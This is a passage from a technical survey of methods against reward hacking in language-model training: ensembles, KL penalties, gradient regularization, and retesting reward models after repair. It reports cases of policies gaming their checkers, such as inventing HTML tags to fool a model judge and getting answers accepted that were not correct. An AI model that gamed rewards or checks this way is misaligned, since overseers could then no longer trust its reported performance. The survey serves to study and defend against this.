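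Two other methods use the reward model's own weaknesses. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains one policy to exploit a frozen reward model while an auditor learns to recognize exploits from the model's internal representations. An auditor trained in one domain also helped suppress exploits in others. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model so that it stops overestimating unfamiliar answers, and reports that policies trained on it don't need a KL penalty. With the original reward model, policies trained without the penalty performed much worse than policies trained with it.

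### Why ensembles leave some exploits

Averaging several reward models helps if they make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much. If each of $M$ models has errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and any two models' errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$v = \sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{M} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\rho\Big).$$

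If the errors average to zero for each prompt and have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the highest-scoring of $n$ candidates has an average score across models that exceeds its true quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln n}$ in expectation. With $\sigma=1$ and 1,000 candidates, this bound is 3.7 for one model. Averaging five models reduces it to 1.7 if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 2.9 if the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, adding more models can't reduce it below 2.6.

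Disagreement between the models in an ensemble doesn't reveal the errors they share. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the models' scores alone can identify shared errors, so a tester needs a reference judgement from outside the ensemble. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning, but some exploits still got high scores from every member.

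Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement between two reward models had a correlation with quality of only −0.05 on ordinary answers, but −0.70 on answers from their attack. Disagreement is therefore useful for finding exploits, but penalizing it throughout training would mostly add noise.

### Limits on how far the policy moves

A KL penalty is still the most common safeguard in 2026, according to Lambert. It leaves every score unchanged and only makes it costly for the policy to move towards an exploit. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show what this can guarantee when an automatic checker gives each answer a reward of 0 or 1. If $p_H$ is the probability that the policy writes an exploit, then

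$$|p_H - p_{H,\text{ref}}| \le \sqrt{\frac{\text{KL}}{2}}, \qquad \text{KL} \le \frac{1-p_0}{\beta},$$

where $p_{H,\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy's probability of writing an exploit and $p_0$ is the share of its answers that the checker accepts. The second bound assumes idealized training in very small steps.

This method guarantees that exploits rise by no more than 10 percentage points only if the divergence stays below 0.02 per answer. If the checker accepts half the answers at the start, this requires $\beta=25$. Even perfect training would then make an accepted answer only about 4% more likely relative to a rejected one, so the policy would learn almost nothing. Smaller penalties can still help in practice, but without a useful guarantee.

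*GARDO* applies the penalty only where it seems necessary. It compares an image's ranking under the main reward with its ranking under two other reward models, and penalizes roughly the 10% of images whose main-reward ranking most exceeds the other two. The remaining images can improve freely. However, an exploit that raises an image's ranking similarly under all three models is not penalized.

Choosing the strength of the penalty is also difficult. *MONA* (2025) points out that developers can't easily judge the right strength if they can't detect exploitation. Moya and colleagues prove a more general limit. Swapping the labels of the correct answers and the exploits that a checker accepts would leave the rewards and the whole training record unchanged, so no method that uses only that record can guarantee fewer exploits without also risking fewer correct answers.

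Information about correctness can get around this limit. In one experiment, a small language model had to replace a sequence of digits, but the checker looked only at the last two. After ordinary GRPO training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Moya and colleagues then had a trusted judge audit accepted answers and adjusted each update to lower the probability of the exploits it found. Correctness rose to 97.2% when the judge audited every accepted answer, and to 95.2% when it audited a quarter of them. The checker still had the same flaw, so another policy could exploit it.

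### Keeping the policy where the reward is accurate

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to steer the policy away from inaccurate parts of the reward without keeping it close to where it started. If $V(\theta)$ is the expected reward of a policy with parameters $\theta$, they maximize

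$$V(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\theta V(\theta)\|^2.$$

The penalty favours flat maxima, where small changes to the policy's weights hardly change its expected reward. The implementation computes the policy gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients gives the correction.

Ackermann and colleagues' penalty applies during policy training. It shrinks a derivative with respect to the policy's weights and never differentiates the reward, so it can't mask the reward model's gradients. The input-gradient penalty on image-quality scorers described earlier can, because it changes the reward model itself. Ackermann and colleagues' penalty also leaves the reward model's exploits in place, so anyone who later uses that model for best-of-n will face them.

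Their theory links flatness to accuracy in three steps. The penalty leads training towards flat maxima in the space of policy weights. For a policy with Gaussian noise and a smooth reward, a flat maximum limits how often two similar outputs get very different scores. And if true quality changes only gradually between similar outputs, such a pair must have at least one wrong score. With $s$ standing for the sigmoid, the reward model's loss on preference pairs exceeds the best possible loss by at least

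$$2\,\big(s(m)-s(L\delta)\big)^2\,P,$$

where $P$ is the probability that two of the policy's outputs are within a distance $\delta$ of each other but differ in reward by more than $m$, and $L$ is the fastest rate at which true quality can change. The bound requires $m>L\delta$. With $m=2$ and $L\delta=0.5$, it is $0.13P$. If a tenth of the pairs are like this, the extra loss is at least 0.013.

By this argument, sharp changes in the reward imply errors, but a flat reward can also be wrong. The theory also assumes continuous outputs, and it isn't obvious how to measure the distance between two texts.

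Ackermann and colleagues therefore tested the method on language models from the Qwen 2.5 family. In one set of experiments, a reward model learned from GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences, and the same GPT model judged how often the policy's answers beat reference answers. In the others, policies learned grade-school mathematics, and either a small language model or fixed rules checked their answers. The last two columns show the results with a KL penalty and with the gradient penalty.

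| Measure | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Win rate | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Win rate | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics accuracy, model as judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics accuracy, model as judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
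| Mathematics accuracy, fixed rules | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics accuracy, fixed rules | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The gradient penalty did best in every row. The improvement was largest with the model as judge, which a policy trained without the penalty learned to fool by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The policy gradient grew when this exploitation began, as the theory suggests. The penalty increased the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the answers.

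The comparison with KL is less certain than it looks in the table. Ackermann and colleagues tuned the strength of both penalties for the win-rate experiments but not for mathematics, so a better-chosen KL penalty might have narrowed the gaps in mathematics. They also repeated the 1.5B win-rate experiment with other reward models. With the most accurate of these, a KL penalty whose reference policy they periodically replaced with the current one beat the gradient penalty by 42.4% to 40.2%.

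A flat exploit is the main danger. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge it but say they don't know of a reward with this problem. Tiwari and colleagues' process reward model may have it. Once their policy answered every problem with the same empty sentence, every answer got the same reward, so the policy gradient was close to zero. The penalty would not push such a policy away from that answer, though it might have kept the policy from reaching it. Moya and colleagues give a simpler example, a checker that accepts everything. In a small simulation they ran, gradient regularization failed to stop exploits from becoming more common.

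Testers should leave this penalty out of an attack. If a policy trained with it finds no exploit, the penalty may have kept the policy away from exploits that are still there.

### Testing again after a repair

Retraining a reward model can mask its gradients for the same reason that one-step adversarial training masks a classifier's. An ensemble that takes the lowest of its members' scores can also cause masking, because the gradient passes through only one member at a time, just as it passes through only one step in a process reward model that takes the minimum. Averaging the members' scores avoids this.

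Saved exploits are useful for checking whether old mistakes remain, but a repaired reward model may have learned to recognize them without becoming harder to exploit. The tester therefore has to rerun every attack from scratch, on new prompts and with at least the original budget. At least one kind of attack should be kept out of the repair. The tester should also recompute $\tau$, because the repaired model may use a different scale, and check that the model's accuracy on ordinary outputs hasn't fallen.

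If the old reward model's gradients worked, the tester can use them to compute new exploits on that model and try these on the repaired one. Suppose gradient attacks on the repaired model succeed on 5 of 200 prompts, down from 96 before the repair, while exploits computed on the old model still work on 80. Then the repair has mostly masked the gradient. If both numbers fall to about 5, and search and reinforcement learning also become much less successful, the repair has probably removed many of the exploits.

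The planted exploits also need replacing, since a readout trained on the old model's hidden features may not work on the new one. The detection rate needs measuring again because the repair may have weakened the attacks. If they found 19 of 20 planted exploits before the repair but only 8 afterwards, finding fewer real exploits may be weak evidence that fewer remain.
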